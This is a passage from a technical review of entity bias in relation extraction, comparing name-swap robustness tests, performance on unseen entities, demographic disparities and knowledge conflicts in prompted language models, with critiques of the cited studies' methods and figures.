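If q is 0.24%, a single swap makes the model fail on about one example in 400. The share of examples with at least one failure rises to 2.4% after 10 swaps, 11% after 50 and 38% after 200. A model that is almost always still correct after a single swap could therefore lose more than a third of its correct answers over many swaps. The match with LUKE's 38% is only illustrative, because that figure is a loss of F1 rather than a share of examples.

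The same 38% could also arise if 38% of the examples failed at the first swap and the others never failed. Plotting the score after each round would distinguish the two cases.

A long search also turns up unusual combinations. One TACRED sentence, labelled no_relation, mentions a loan agreement with an organization called the ADF. ENTRE's search ended with the names American Association of University Women and Willingboro Chapter, and LUKE predicted "members". This is entity bias, because LUKE predicted the same relation from the two names alone. But a single random draw would rarely pair an association with what looks like its own local branch.

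ENTRE is therefore a *worst-case* test, which checks whether any names exist that would cause the model to make a mistake. An *average-case* test measures how often an ordinary new name would cause one. The worst case matters if somebody might choose names to deceive the system. The average case is usually more relevant to an engineer filling a knowledge graph from news articles.

Wang and colleagues also offer a faster version that cuts evaluation time by 90% by skipping examples labelled no_relation. They justify this by noting that F1 treats no_relation as the background class. But the faster version would miss errors like the one in the loan sentence, even though such errors lower F1.

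### Test sets with fixed replacements

ENTRED is the benchmark made by applying ENTRE to TACRED. Wang and colleagues distribute it as a single ready-made file in their code repository. A separate script searches for new names against a chosen model, and the example command uses LUKE with 200 repetitions. The instructions don't specify which model was used to make the ready-made file. If the search used only one model, the file is a worst case for that model and a milder test for others.

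Results from other models fit this explanation. Wang, Mo and colleagues tested a RoBERTa classifier on ENTRED, and its F1 fell from 71.1 to 62.3, a loss of only 12%. Mensah and colleagues found no sign that RoBERTa is more robust than LUKE. On their own swapped version of TACRED, which followed ENTRE's approach with names from Wikipedia, LUKE fell from 71.1 to 63.8 and RoBERTa from 70.8 to 61.5, though they don't state how many rounds of swapping they used. Much of LUKE's 28-point fall under ENTRE probably comes from searching against LUKE itself.

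Mensah and colleagues found smaller losses on financial documents, where LUKE fell from 75.0 to 73.4 and RoBERTa from 75.1 to 72.7. Many of those examples link a person to a job title, so the entity types may reveal the relation both before and after the swap. On biomedical text, LUKE lost 5.1 points and RoBERTa 9.8.

He, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Relation Extraction*, built a benchmark called DREB that doesn't depend on the model under test. They trained a separate network to predict the relation from the two names alone, using the pairs in the training set. For each test example, they draw same-type names from Wikidata and use this network to select replacements with little bias. They then keep the version that GPT-2, a 2019 language model, finds most natural. Their measure of naturalness is perplexity:

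log PPL = −(1/n) Σ log P(w_i | w_1, …, w_(i−1))

Here n is the number of words, and each term is the log-probability that GPT-2 assigns to a word given the words before it. A low perplexity means that GPT-2 predicts the text well.

DREB keeps the original mix of relations. The filtered test set from 2022 kept only examples where the names suggest a wrong answer, and He and colleagues found that it had a much smaller share of no_relation examples. A model could do better on such a set just by predicting relations more often.

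| Dataset | LUKE, original | LUKE, DREB | Loss | IRE, original | IRE, DREB | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACRED | 70.82 | 44.40 | 37% | 71.27 | 50.94 | 29% |
| TACREV | 80.16 | 50.60 | 37% | 79.36 | 57.20 | 28% |
| Re-TACRED | 88.92 | 39.40 | 56% | 87.43 | 46.25 | 47% |

On DREB's version of TACRED, LUKE does about as badly as under ENTRE, although DREB's names weren't found by searching for ones that make LUKE fail. They were chosen with the help of a names-only network and evidently cause LUKE trouble too, which suggests that the two models learned similar associations. But DREB isn't an average case either, because it selects names for what they suggest. The paper also doesn't make clear whether a pair with "minimal bias" suggests no relation or a wrong one, which would be a much harsher test.

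The perplexity filter checks that a sentence sounds natural, but not that its label is still correct. This may matter most on Re-TACRED, which has the cleanest labels but the largest losses. Re-TACRED has a relation for two mentions of the same person, such as "Holly" and "her" in the sentence about a jewelry line. If a swap replaces either word with another person's name, the sentence is about two people and the old label is wrong.

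He and colleagues don't mention exempting pronouns. Such pairs make up nearly 10% of TACRED, and only about 37% of Re-TACRED's examples state a relation, so swapping names could make the labels wrong for perhaps a quarter of the examples that count towards recall. Models trained on swapped names, which a later section covers, score 78 and 82 on this test set. These scores might mean most of the labels are correct, or that similar swaps in training taught the models to keep the old label.

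### One random swap

In *Pointing out the Shortcomings of Relation Extraction Models with Semantically Motivated Adversarials*, Nolano, Blum and colleagues (2024) drew each replacement once, without searching for names that would make a model fail. They applied each of four replacement strategies to the subject, the object or both, which gave 12 test sets. The table shows the F1 scores when both names are replaced. They call the IRE model TYP-Marker.

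| Strategy | Source of the new names | Example | LUKE | IRE | Average of seven models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa | 72.0 | 72.0 | 68.0 |
| Same role | Examples of the same relation | Michelangelo painted the Scream | 64.9 | 63.3 | 48.1 |
| Same type | Examples of another relation, with the same entity type | Barack Obama painted the Balloon Girl | 57.3 | 48.4 | 39.2 |
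| Different type | Examples of another relation, with a different entity type | Stratolaunch painted the Berlin Wall | 31.7 | 15.5 | 16.0 |
| Masking | Mask tokens | Both names hidden | 27.7 | 36.0 | 14.5 |

The study's headline figure, an average F1 loss of 48.5%, covers all 12 test sets, half of which hide names or change their type. The average loss for the three same-type sets is 34%. The headline figure is also miscalculated. For example, SpanBERT's 12 scores average 35.0, but the paper lists 26.1. Recalculating from the individual scores gives an overall loss of about 47%.

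A more serious problem is that the scores before and after the swaps come from different sets of sentences. Nolano and colleagues could swap names only in the 6,277 sentences where both entities had a Wikidata entry, but they compared the results with scores on the full test set. One model, SuRE, fell from 74.8 to 37.7 when they replaced just the subject, using one from another example of the same relation. LUKE lost only 2.8 points from the same change. SuRE's loss is large for such a mild swap, which suggests that something other than the names contributed.

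Comparing the same-role and same-type results avoids this problem, since both use the same sentences and real names from the dataset. The main difference is whether the new names come from examples of the right relation or of another one. With names from another relation, LUKE scores 7.6 points lower, IRE 14.9 points lower, and the seven models 9 points lower on average. The comparison probably gives the cleanest estimate here of how much the associations between names and relations affect predictions on full sentences.

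The following table compares the losses on TACRED under the different ways of choosing names.

| Test | How the new names were chosen | Model | Before | After | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENTRE | Search against the tested model, up to 200 rounds | LUKE | 72.7 | 45.0 | 38% |
| DREB | Selection by a names-only network | LUKE | 70.8 | 44.4 | 37% |
| Nolano and colleagues, same type | One draw from examples of other relations | LUKE | 72.0 | 57.3 | 20% |
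| ENTRED | Ready-made file | RoBERTa | 71.1 | 62.3 | 12% |
| Mensah and colleagues | Random, number of rounds not stated | LUKE | 71.1 | 63.8 | 10% |

LUKE's loss ranges from 10% to 38%, depending largely on how hard the researchers looked for damaging names. The tests also use different examples, so small differences between their scores mean little. For instance, IRE scores slightly lower after one same-type swap in the study by Nolano and colleagues (48.4) than after ENTRE's search (49.3). A likely reason is that ENTRE's test set still contains pronouns and other mentions that were never changed.

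### Renaming whole documents

Document-level relation extraction is the task of finding every relation in a text of several sentences. Meng and colleagues renamed the entities in each test document five times at random, without searching for names that caused errors, so their results show the average effect of renaming. They tested three model designs, each with two encoders, on two datasets of Wikipedia passages. F1 fell by 21% to 31%, with the best model's score dropping from 79.3 to 57.0. The score of GPT-4 Turbo, which was given three worked examples, also fell, from 32.4 to 23.1.

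These losses are larger than RoBERTa's 12% or 13% on single sentences, even though nobody chose the names to cause errors. One reason may be that the procedure changes over 92% of the names in a document at once, and a document has about 20 entities. Another may be that many of the relations hold between entities that never appear in the same sentence. For those relations, the relative loss was about twice as large.

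Modarressi and colleagues measured *pairwise consistency*, the share of correctly extracted relations that a model still extracts after the swap. This measure follows the same relations before and after, so it avoids the unequal baselines in some of the other studies. A RoBERTa-based model scored 68.6%. If about a tenth of the swapped labels are invalid, a perfect model would score about 90%, so roughly 21 of the 31 lost points would come from model errors. Some of those 21 points may also be due to chance, because the measure starts only from correct predictions, some of which may have been lucky, and doesn't count errors that a new name corrects.

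### Missed relations and unfamiliar names

After a swap, the models mostly miss relations rather than predict wrong ones. Nolano and colleagues found that LUKE predicted no_relation 1.7% less often than it appears in the true labels on the standard test set, but 8.4% more often when both names were replaced with others of the same type. Wang and colleagues give five examples of sentences that state a relation but that LUKE got wrong under ENTRE. In four of them, it switched to no_relation.

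Meng and colleagues found the same pattern in documents. On one dataset, a BERT-based model's recall fell from 65.5 to 37.3, while its precision fell only from 84.6 to 81.5.

Here, the model seems to extract the relation stated in the sentence only when a name is familiar, whereas entity bias is usually described as familiar names suggesting a wrong relation. In practice, the resulting knowledge graph is missing facts rather than full of false ones.

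Nolano and colleagues also conclude that the models rely on the surface forms of names rather than on entity types, because after a swap the models often failed to predict a relation that fits the new pair of types. But they appear to count no_relation as not fitting, so this result largely repeats the finding about missed relations. Their scores suggest that types matter a great deal. LUKE scored 57.3 when both names changed but their types stayed the same, and 31.7 when the types changed too. Some of that further drop may not reflect model error, because changing a type can make the original label wrong.

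A random replacement is usually also more obscure than the name it replaces. Meng and colleagues counted how many Wikidata relations each renamed entity takes part in. In one of their test sets, the median fell from 81 to 13 after renaming. The share of mentions that also occur in the training data fell from 27.3% to 6.9%. ENTRE's list of 902,007 people must also be mostly names that a model has rarely or never seen. A swap can therefore lower the score by removing a helpful association, adding a misleading one, or introducing an unfamiliar name.

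## Performance on entities absent from the training data

A swapped-in name is often absent from the training data, and it also appears in a sentence written about another entity. To separate the two effects, researchers leave the test sentences unchanged and sort them by whether their names appear in the training data.

Taillé, Guigue and colleagues (2021), in *Separating Retention from Extraction in the Evaluation of End-to-end Relation Extraction*, sort the relations in a test set into three groups. Suppose a test sentence gives Seattle as Bill's city of birth. The relation is an *exact match* if the training data does too. It is a *partial match* if the training data contains another city_of_birth relation with Bill as the subject or Seattle as the object. Otherwise it is *new*.

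A relation can be absent from the training data even when one of its entity names is present. *A Multi-granularity Interaction Network for Relational Triple Extraction* (Luo, Chen and Zhan, 2026) gives a test sentence that names Mexicans as the inhabitants of Mexico. The relation between the two words is new, but a training sentence discusses Mexico's currency and leader. Grouping test examples by whether their relation is new is therefore looser than testing on unseen entities, whose names never occur in the training data. The grouping also leaves out pairs labelled no_relation, since they have no relation to look up.

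### A lookup table as a baseline

Taillé and colleagues study end-to-end relation extraction, in which a model must find both the entities and the relations between them. Their baseline is the *retention heuristic*, which does not use context. It gives each mention or relation that occurs in the training data its most frequent label there, and extracts nothing else.

The table shows F1 scores on two datasets. A relation counts as correct only if the model also gets the boundaries and types of both entities right. SpERT and TABTO find entities and relations jointly, while PURE uses one encoder to find entities and another to classify the relations between them. Ent-SpERT is SpERT without its separate representation of the words between the entities.

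| Dataset and model | Exact match | Partial match | New | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL04, share of relations | 23% | 34% | 43% | |
| Retention heuristic | 90.9 | – | – | 35.5 |
| Ent-SpERT | 92.3 | 60.8 | 54.2 | 64.7 |
| SpERT | 91.4 | 66.9 | 58.5 | 69.0 |
| TABTO | 92.6 | 72.1 | 64.7 | 73.8 |
| PURE | 89.9 | 66.6 | 58.5 | 68.2 |
| ACE05, share of relations | 23% | 63% | 14% | |
| Retention heuristic | 34.3 | – | – | 20.8 |
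| Ent-SpERT | 75.1 | 48.4 | 36.3 | 53.9 |
| SpERT | 82.6 | 55.6 | 38.4 | 60.6 |
| TABTO | 81.6 | 58.1 | 38.5 | 61.7 |
| PURE | 84.1 | 57.9 | 44.0 | 62.6 |

On CoNLL04, the lookup table does about as well as the neural models on exact matches, so a high score on them does not show whether a model reads the sentence. Without the exact matches, SpERT's overall score would be about 62 instead of 69.

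The heuristic does much worse on ACE05, where many mentions are common nouns or pronouns. A word such as "it" can refer to anything, so its label in one sentence does not reliably predict its label in another. On exact matches in ACE05, the models beat the heuristic by 41 to 50 points, so they must be using context. On SciERC, a dataset of scientific terms, only five test relations are exact matches and the heuristic scores 0.7.

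Every model scores highest on exact matches and lowest on new relations. Much of this gap probably comes from the difficulty of finding unfamiliar entities, although Taillé and colleagues take the gap as confirmation that models retain relations from training. On CoNLL04, SpERT's F1 for recognising entities is 95.4 for mentions that occur in the training data and 81.2 for those that don't. If these were independent chances of finding each mention, SpERT would find both entities 91% of the time when they were familiar and 66% when they were not. Its relation scores are 91.4 for exact matches and 58.5 for new relations. A model that receives the two entities already marked, as in TACRED, doesn't have to find them.

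The gap in entity recognition persists in newer models. In *Padārtha* (2026), a benchmark for recognising entities in classical Sanskrit, every model found familiar names far more reliably than unseen ones. The gap was largest for models trained on the dataset, whereas Google's Gemini found 55.6% to 67.2% of the unseen names.

### Swapping the subject and the object

Taillé and colleagues also ran a more direct test of retention. They took CoNLL04 sentences with exactly one "Kill" or "Located in" relation and swapped the two names. One sentence became "President Lincoln, who assassinated John Wilkes Booth, was an actor." The context and entity types stay the same, so a model that relied only on them would extract the new relation as easily as the old one. A model that still extracts Booth as Lincoln's killer must be using the names.

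| Relation and model | Original sentence | Swapped sentence, relation now stated | Swapped sentence, old relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill, Ent-SpERT | 85.1 | 35.4 | 58.5 |
| Kill, SpERT | 86.2 | 35.0 | 57.8 |
| Kill, TABTO | 89.6 | 27.6 | 59.5 |
| Kill, PURE | 84.1 | 52.3 | 14.3 |
| Located in, Ent-SpERT | 78.3 | 30.3 | 24.8 |
| Located in, SpERT | 75.0 | 24.9 | 33.5 |
| Located in, TABTO | 85.3 | 36.1 | 34.9 |
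| Located in, PURE | 81.2 | 59.3 | 5.1 |

The last column gives the F1 for the relation that the sentence no longer states, so lower is better. For killings, every model except PURE scored higher on the old relation than on the new one. This is some of the clearest evidence that entity names can lead a model to predict a relation the sentence doesn't state.

The "Located in" results are harder to interpret. When the dateline "MILAN, Italy" becomes "Italy, MILAN", a person would probably still conclude that Milan is in Italy, but the test counts that conclusion as an error.

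It is also unclear where the models learned the old relations. The fact that Booth killed Lincoln appears in the training set, but it also appears in BERT's pretraining text, and Taillé and colleagues acknowledge that pretraining may be the source. They could have checked this by separating the sentences whose relation also occurs in the training set. The experiment is small too, since CoNLL04's whole test set has 288 sentences.

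Taillé and colleagues attribute PURE's better results to its use of entity types when it classifies a pair. That is plausible, but PURE also differs from the other models in having two separate encoders. Its errors were mostly missed relations, as were those of models after same-type swaps. Its recall on killings fell from 81.3 to 44.0, and its precision from 87.2 to 65.2.

### Overlap in other datasets

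Exact matches are even more common in two other datasets for end-to-end extraction. Luo and colleagues found that they make up 77% of test relations in NYT and 85% in WebNLG. They also used NYT-R and WebNLG-R, versions that Lee and colleagues rearranged in 2022 to contain more new relations, which lowered the shares to 14% and 44%. Three models from 2020 and 2021 scored 26 to 28 points lower on NYT-R than on NYT, and 20 to 26 points lower on WebNLG-R than on WebNLG. Rearranging a dataset changes both the training and test data, so unfamiliar relations aren't the only cause of these drops.

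Progress on the standard datasets has carried over poorly to unseen entities. OneRel had set a new best score on those datasets, but in tests for *RTF* (2024) it scored 63.9 on NYT-R, while TPLinker, a model from 2020, scored 64.7. *RTF* takes this as evidence that OneRel tends to memorize rather than generalize. The 0.8-point difference is too small to support that conclusion, and OneRel beat TPLinker by 1.0 point on WebNLG-R.

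Training and test data can overlap in their sentences as well as in their names. In *Memorization vs. Generalization*, Elangovan, He and Verspoor (2021) measured sentence overlap by finding the training example most similar to each test example. They represented each text by its word counts, excluding stop words, and computed the cosine similarity, which is 100 when two texts use the same words in the same proportions.

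For relation extraction, Elangovan and colleagues used AIMed, a dataset of protein interactions. It has no official test set, so researchers usually divide its examples at random into ten parts and test on each in turn. One sentence can yield several examples with different proteins marked, and a random division puts some of them in the training data and others in the test data. Elangovan and colleagues compared the random division with one that keeps each document's examples together.

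| AIMed | Random division | Documents kept together |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity, single words | 97.0 | 67.1 |
| Similarity, three-word sequences | 73.2 | 20.8 |
| F1, BiLSTM | 71.7 | 58.7 |
| F1, convolutional network | 69.9 | 56.1 |
| F1, BioBERT | 77.9 | 64.4 |

All three models lost 13 to 14 points, even though placeholders such as PROTEIN1 had replaced every protein name. Hiding names therefore doesn't stop a model from benefiting from familiar text. A study that compares seen and unseen names should also keep all sentences from a document in the same split, or the effect of familiar sentences may look like an effect of the names.

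In a dataset for recognising genes, 2,308 of the 6,331 gene names in the test set also occur in the training set. When Elangovan and colleagues measured BERT's recall on only these overlapping names, it was 87.8, compared with 84.5 on the whole test set, so familiar names helped only a little.

Testing on a different dataset is stricter still. *Relation Extraction or Pattern Matching?* (2025) covers only biographical relations, because popular datasets have few other relations in common. Models that scored high on their own dataset had serious performance gaps on others.

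### Names still help when they are new

If models used names only to recall relations from training, a new name should help no more than a placeholder. Zhou and Chen tested this by removing every test example that contained an entity from the training data, which left 4,599 examples in TACRED and TACREV and 3,815 in Re-TACRED. They then compared models given only a placeholder showing the entity's type with models given both the type and the name.

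| Encoder | Input | TACRED | TACREV | Re-TACRED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Type only | 75.2 | 82.7 | 83.8 |
| BERT-base | Type and name | 75.8 | 83.7 | 87.0 |
| BERT-large | Type only | 75.8 | 83.7 | 85.6 |
| BERT-large | Type and name | 77.0 | 85.3 | 89.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | Type only | 69.4 | 78.8 | 82.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | Type and name | 78.7 | 86.9 | 91.7 |

The models given entity names did better with every encoder on every dataset. This is the best evidence against hiding names altogether, because the models can't have used the names to recall a relation from the training set.

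The size of the benefit from names is less certain. RoBERTa gained 8 to 10 points from names, but its two inputs also differ in format. The placeholders are new special tokens, which RoBERTa handles badly, whereas the version with names uses ordinary punctuation and words. BERT used new tokens in both versions, so its gains of 0.6 to 4.2 points are a better estimate. On TACRED, BERT gained 0.6 and 1.2 points, compared with 1.9 and 2.3 on the full test set. Part of the usual benefit of names may therefore depend on those names appearing in the training data.

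TACRED's labelling errors are unlikely to explain the gains from names, because those gains are largest on Re-TACRED, which has the cleanest labels. The errors do exaggerate the value of entity *types*. When Zhou and Chen kept only the TACRED test examples whose labels Re-TACRED had left unchanged, the benefit of adding types to the markers shrank to between 0.5 and 1.5 points.

The TACRED scores in the table are all higher than those on the full test set, but Zhou and Chen warn that the two sets of scores aren't comparable because the filtered sets have a different mix of labels.

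The filter also removes many of the examples where entity bias is most likely. It keeps an example only if neither entity appears in the training data. Countries, religions and common job titles recur throughout TACRED, so the filter must have removed most pairs that include one, probably including those in the sentences about ShopperTrak and the U.S. and about Bibi and Islam. Although the test shows that new names are useful, it can't measure how often familiar names mislead a model.

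### What carries over to a new name

A new name can carry several kinds of information that a broad type label leaves out.

The two names may resemble each other, as relatives' surnames or two versions of one person's name often do. Re-TACRED includes the second case as a relation, which may be why names help most there.

The words in a name can also indicate a finer type. "University" or "Bank" shows what kind of organization the name refers to, even if the model has never encountered it. When the type label is wrong, as with the Thomas More Law Center, the name allows the model to correct it. Names of people and places can also hint at a country or an ethnic group, because BERT splits a rare name into shorter pieces that it has seen in other names.

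An entity that is absent from TACRED may still have appeared often in a model's pretraining data. BERT and RoBERTa were pretrained on text that includes Wikipedia, so "unseen" means only that the name wasn't in the fine-tuning data.

All of these can mislead as well as help. Wang and colleagues (2022) point out that a name such as Duke University may suggest schools_attended when the words "work at" indicate employee_of. A model could make the same mistake about a university it had never encountered. A surname that hints at a nationality is even weaker evidence, since many people with that surname have a different nationality.

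Zhou and Chen's result is therefore compatible with the large losses that occur when names are swapped for ones chosen to cause errors. Suppose that, in 1,000 sentences, a model that sees names avoids 60 errors that a model with placeholders would make, but makes 40 new ones because of entity bias. It makes 20 fewer errors overall, but a search for damaging names could produce many more than 40 errors from entity bias.

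Names in natural sentences also appear in their usual contexts. A sentence about layoffs at a staffing firm will normally contain a company name, which helps the model interpret the sentence. Replacing that name with Yoruba Academy makes the name a source of error. The filtered test estimates how useful names are in ordinary text, while the swaps measure how badly a model does when names don't fit their contexts.

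### False facts in a knowledge base

Knowledge graphs often store an extracted relation without its source sentence, so a later user can't easily see that the model misread the text. IRE predicted "religion" for the sentence about Bibi, who refused demands to convert to Islam. The graph would list her as a Muslim, although the sentence implies that she wasn't one. In another example from Wang and colleagues, Alan Gross is in a Cuban military hospital with his jailers. His correct relation to Cuba is country of residence, but IRE predicted origin, both from the full sentence and from the names alone.

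Such errors can be common. At the error rate Rosenman and colleagues found on Wikipedia sentences, their classifier would have added about 3,400 false statements about people's religions to a graph. Hiding the names might not prevent such errors, because the entity types alone could cause them.

Requiring several sentences to support a fact before adding it to the graph gives less protection when the model's errors are not independent. A model that associates a particular person with a particular country may make the same mistake in every sentence that mentions both, and these repeated mistakes would then count as support for the false fact.

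False facts can also spread to other models. Many datasets use *distant supervision*, which labels a sentence by looking up its two entities in an existing database. If the database wrongly lists Bibi as a Muslim, a sentence that mentions her and Islam may become a training example for the religion relation.

### Differences between groups of people

Names can indicate a person's gender or origin, so errors may affect some groups more than others. *Towards Understanding Gender Bias in Relation Extraction* (Gaut, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced the WikiGenderBias dataset to look for such differences. The people in its test set don't appear in its training set, so the model couldn't have memorized facts about them.

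The model extracted the spouse relation more reliably for men than for women. A shortage of examples of women can't explain this, because most of the spouse examples in the dataset are about women, according to *The Lifecycle of "Facts"*. Results also differed by gender for occupations, but not for birth dates or birthplaces. A knowledge graph built with such a model would be more likely to omit a woman's marriage than a man's.

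Some of the disparity can arise before relation extraction begins, because a system that misses a person's name can't extract any relation for that person. The same survey describes tests that put different names into fixed sentences such as "<Name> is going to school". Entity recognisers did worse on average with nonwhite names than with white ones.

Layegh, Payberah and Matskin (2025, *IntersectionRE*) studied gender and ancestry together. They took people's gender and citizenship from Wikidata and assigned each country to a broad ancestry group, which is a crude measure. Women make up 12% of the people in each of their two datasets, and the European/Western group makes up 71% of one and 85% of the other. The table gives F1 scores for REBEL, a model that writes relations as text, after training on each dataset.

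| Ancestry group | NYT-10, women | NYT-10, men | Wiki-ZSL, women | Wiki-ZSL, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 0.000 | 0.756 | 1.000 | 0.600 |
| Asian | 0.773 | 0.902 | 0.444 | 0.795 |
| European/Western | 0.795 | 0.805 | 0.774 | 0.737 |
| Latino/Caribbean | 0.889 | 0.911 | 0.800 | 0.769 |
| Middle Eastern | 0.870 | 0.890 | 1.000 | 0.826 |

Men score higher than women in every ancestry group on NYT-10, but women score higher in all but one group on Wiki-ZSL. The model also does not do best on the people who appear most often in its training data, since European/Western men score lower than several much smaller groups. The only difference that is large and in the same direction on both datasets is that Asian women score lower than Asian men.

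The extreme scores probably come from only a few examples. African women are 0.3% of each dataset, or about five of Wiki-ZSL's 1,766 test examples if the test set has the same proportions. Layegh and colleagues caution that the results may be unreliable for small groups.

This affects their overall measure, the average difference in F1 between any two groups. It is 0.226 on NYT-10, but leaving out African women reduces it to 0.071. Adding synthetic training sentences about underrepresented groups appeared to cut the average difference from 0.226 to 0.080, but with that group left out, it would have risen slightly, from 0.071 to 0.078.

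The published false-positive rates don't show whether models extract more false facts about some groups than others. For Wiki-ZSL, every rate is exactly one minus the F1 score, so the rates add no information. A more informative test would put names associated with different groups into the same sentences and count the false relations for each group. With enough sentences per group to distinguish a real difference from chance, it would show whether the names cause the disparity.

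## Large language models and what they already know about entities

A fine-tuned classifier can learn from its training set to associate the name Washington with the residence relation. A prompted language model needs no such training set and answers from a prompt containing a sentence, two entities and a list of relations. Any association it makes between two names and a relation usually comes from pretraining.

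The associations that language models store about entities are mostly true, which makes the resulting errors harder to notice. Wang, Mo and colleagues give GPT-3.5 the sentence "Bill Gates went to Microsoft Building 99" and two relations to choose from, founder and visitor. The model chooses founder, which is true of Gates but not stated in the sentence. To detect this kind of error, researchers need text that conflicts with what the model has stored.

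### Editing a text so that it contradicts a known fact

The usual test comes from question answering. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) took passages that answered a question and replaced the answer with another entity, usually of the same type. One altered passage said that the United States declared war on Taiwan, rather than Germany, in 1917. If a model still answers "Germany", it is using what it memorized in training instead of the passage.

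They kept only the questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage. Let p_o be the share of edited passages for which it gives the original answer, and p_s the share for which it gives the substitute. The memorization ratio is

M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

In this study, much of the memory came from fine-tuning. The main model, T5, was fine-tuned on questions typed into a search engine. Its ratio was 29.5% on the training questions and 27.1% on new questions whose answers occurred in training, but only 1.5% on new questions whose answers did not. The training setup also affects the ratio. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports ratios below 3.6% on the same dataset for a model trained with several passages per question.

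The ratio leaves out answers that match neither entity. When Longpre and colleagues examined 40 of these, they found that the model had invented 19 and that three were other names for the original answer. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that a low ratio can also mean the model never knew the original fact.

### Conflicts between two relations

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, adapted the test to relation extraction. They took pairs of names from Re-TACRED and put each pair into a sentence that states a different relation between entities of the same types. They kept only the pairs whose original relation the model could name without seeing any sentence.

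The table shows results for text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model from 2022, and the small Llama-2-7B-chat. There were up to 16 worked examples, each a sentence with a similarly false fact and its correct answer.

| Model and prompt | New relation | Original relation | Memorization ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003, plain | 73.9% | 21.5% | 22.5% |
| text-davinci-003, with worked examples | 78.7% | 13.7% | 14.8% |
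| Llama-2-7B-chat, plain | 15.3% | 67.6% | 81.6% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, with worked examples | 76.3% | 14.8% | 16.2% |

Worked examples raised Llama-2's share of correct answers from 15% to 76%, so it could evidently extract the right answer from most of the sentences. The examples may have led Llama-2 to use the sentence, or only to avoid the relation it had memorized, which was always wrong in this test. Adding "based on the given text" to the question helped neither model.

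The ratio also reflects reliance on entity types. Suppose a model answers employee_of for every pair of a person and an organization. Without a sentence, it will get the original relation right whenever that relation is employee_of. It will then give the same answer for the new sentence, and the test will count this as memory of the names. Replacing the names in the sentence with invented ones of the same types would provide a control. If the model still answered employee_of, the original names would not be the cause.

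### A causal model that changes names at the input

Wang, Mo and colleagues start from the same three variables as the 2022 causal graph described earlier: the text X, the entities E and the output Y. They note that the arrow between X and E could run in either direction, because both versions describe the same probabilities:

P(X) · P(E|X) · P(Y|X,E) = P(E) · P(X|E) · P(Y|X,E)

If the entities influence the text, they are a confounder, a common cause of the text and the label. The standard correction averages the prediction over all possible entities, weighted by how common they are:

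P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_E P(Y | X, E) · P(E)

This average is hard to compute for a large network, so Wang, Mo and colleagues add a variable M for the input layer, through which X and E affect Y. They then change the names at that layer. M is the layer of word vectors in a fine-tuned model and the prompt in a prompted model.

The aim is to keep what similar entities share, such as being a technology executive, and blur what is specific to one of them, such as having founded Microsoft. In practice, the boundary between the two depends on which entities count as similar, since the graph doesn't determine it.

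For the fine-tuned version, they find the k nearest neighbours e_1, …, e_k of each name token's vector e_0. During training, they replace e_0 with a random mixture

e′ = Σ λ_i · e_i, where every λ_i ≥ 0 and Σ λ_i = 1

The sum runs from i = 0 to k. At test time, the method uses the centre of the region these mixtures cover. The paper's illustration gives Steve Jobs and Jeff Bezos as neighbours of Bill Gates. However, RoBERTa has vectors for tokens rather than for people, and the nearest neighbours of a piece of a surname may not come from the names of similar people.

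They trained RoBERTa on TACRED with k = 3 and tested it on TACRED and on ENTRED, the version with replaced names.

| Training method | TACRED | ENTRED |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.1 | 62.3 |
| Names masked | 61.4 | 61.9 |
| Names swapped at random within a type | 66.6 | 65.8 |
| Neighbour mixtures | 70.8 | 68.0 |
| Ordinary, with entity types in the input | 74.6 | 68.9 |
| Neighbour mixtures, with entity types in the input | 75.3 | 71.8 |

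Neighbour mixtures raised F1 on ENTRED by 5.7 points and lowered it on TACRED by only 0.3 points. Adding entity types to the input alone raised F1 on ENTRED by 6.6 points, so much of RoBERTa's loss on replaced names seems to come from failing to recognise the entity type of an unfamiliar name. With the types given, mixtures added a further 2.9 points, which is better evidence that the method reduces reliance on particular names.

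Users of a model such as GPT-3.5 can't change its word vectors, so Wang, Mo and colleagues also wrote a prompt with the same purpose:

1. Replace each name in the sentence with a placeholder, such as "subject_entity".
2. Ask the model for two entities similar to the original one.
3. Define the placeholder as any of the three entities, listed in random order.
4. Put the definitions before the sentence and ask for the relation.

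With this prompt, GPT-3.5 outputs "visitor" for the sentence about Gates. The prompt lowered text-davinci-003's memorization ratio by up to 17.6 points on the conflict sentences from Zhou and colleagues.

Leaving out the definitions lowered the ratio to zero, but F1 fell from 71.8 to 37.9, so a model can have a perfect ratio and still extract relations poorly. The ratio rose considerably when the original subject and object were at the same position in their lists, apparently because the model could pair the two names again. This suggests that the pair triggers the model's memory more than either name alone does.

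The team removed every example labelled no_relation, because that answer could also mean the model was abstaining. This excludes an important kind of conflict, such as the sentence about Gates, which would be labelled no_relation because TACRED has no visitor relation.

### Renamed texts and newer models

Besides GPT-4 Turbo, Meng and colleagues ran their document-level test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose F1 fell from 16.0 to 13.0 after renaming. They then added a renamed copy of each worked example to the prompt and told the model to rely on the context. GPT-4 Turbo gained 2.0 points on renamed documents and 1.9 on the originals, so the gap stayed at about 9 points. The new prompt improved extraction in general without making the model noticeably less dependent on names. They tested GPT-4 Turbo on only a fifth of the documents to save money.

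The closest evidence for models from 2025 and 2026 comes from question answering. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini et al., 2026) has 1,200 questions about 100 Wikipedia passages and ten fictitious versions of each passage, with invented names and altered numbers. It tests nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-27B.

When the correct answer changed with the passage, all nine models did worse on questions that required reasoning, by 6.5 to 8.1 points. On questions whose answer is stated in the text, which are closer to relation extraction, the losses ranged from 1.9 to 9.3 points and were statistically significant for six models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 3.1 points on these questions, which could be due to chance.

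The models almost never gave the real-world answer when asked about a fictitious passage, and such answers made up only 1.0% to 3.2% of their errors on reasoning questions. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that direct recall is not the main cause of the losses. This is convincing for entirely invented passages, but they contain few familiar names that could prompt recall. Conflict sentences keep the familiar names, so they are much more likely to prompt it.

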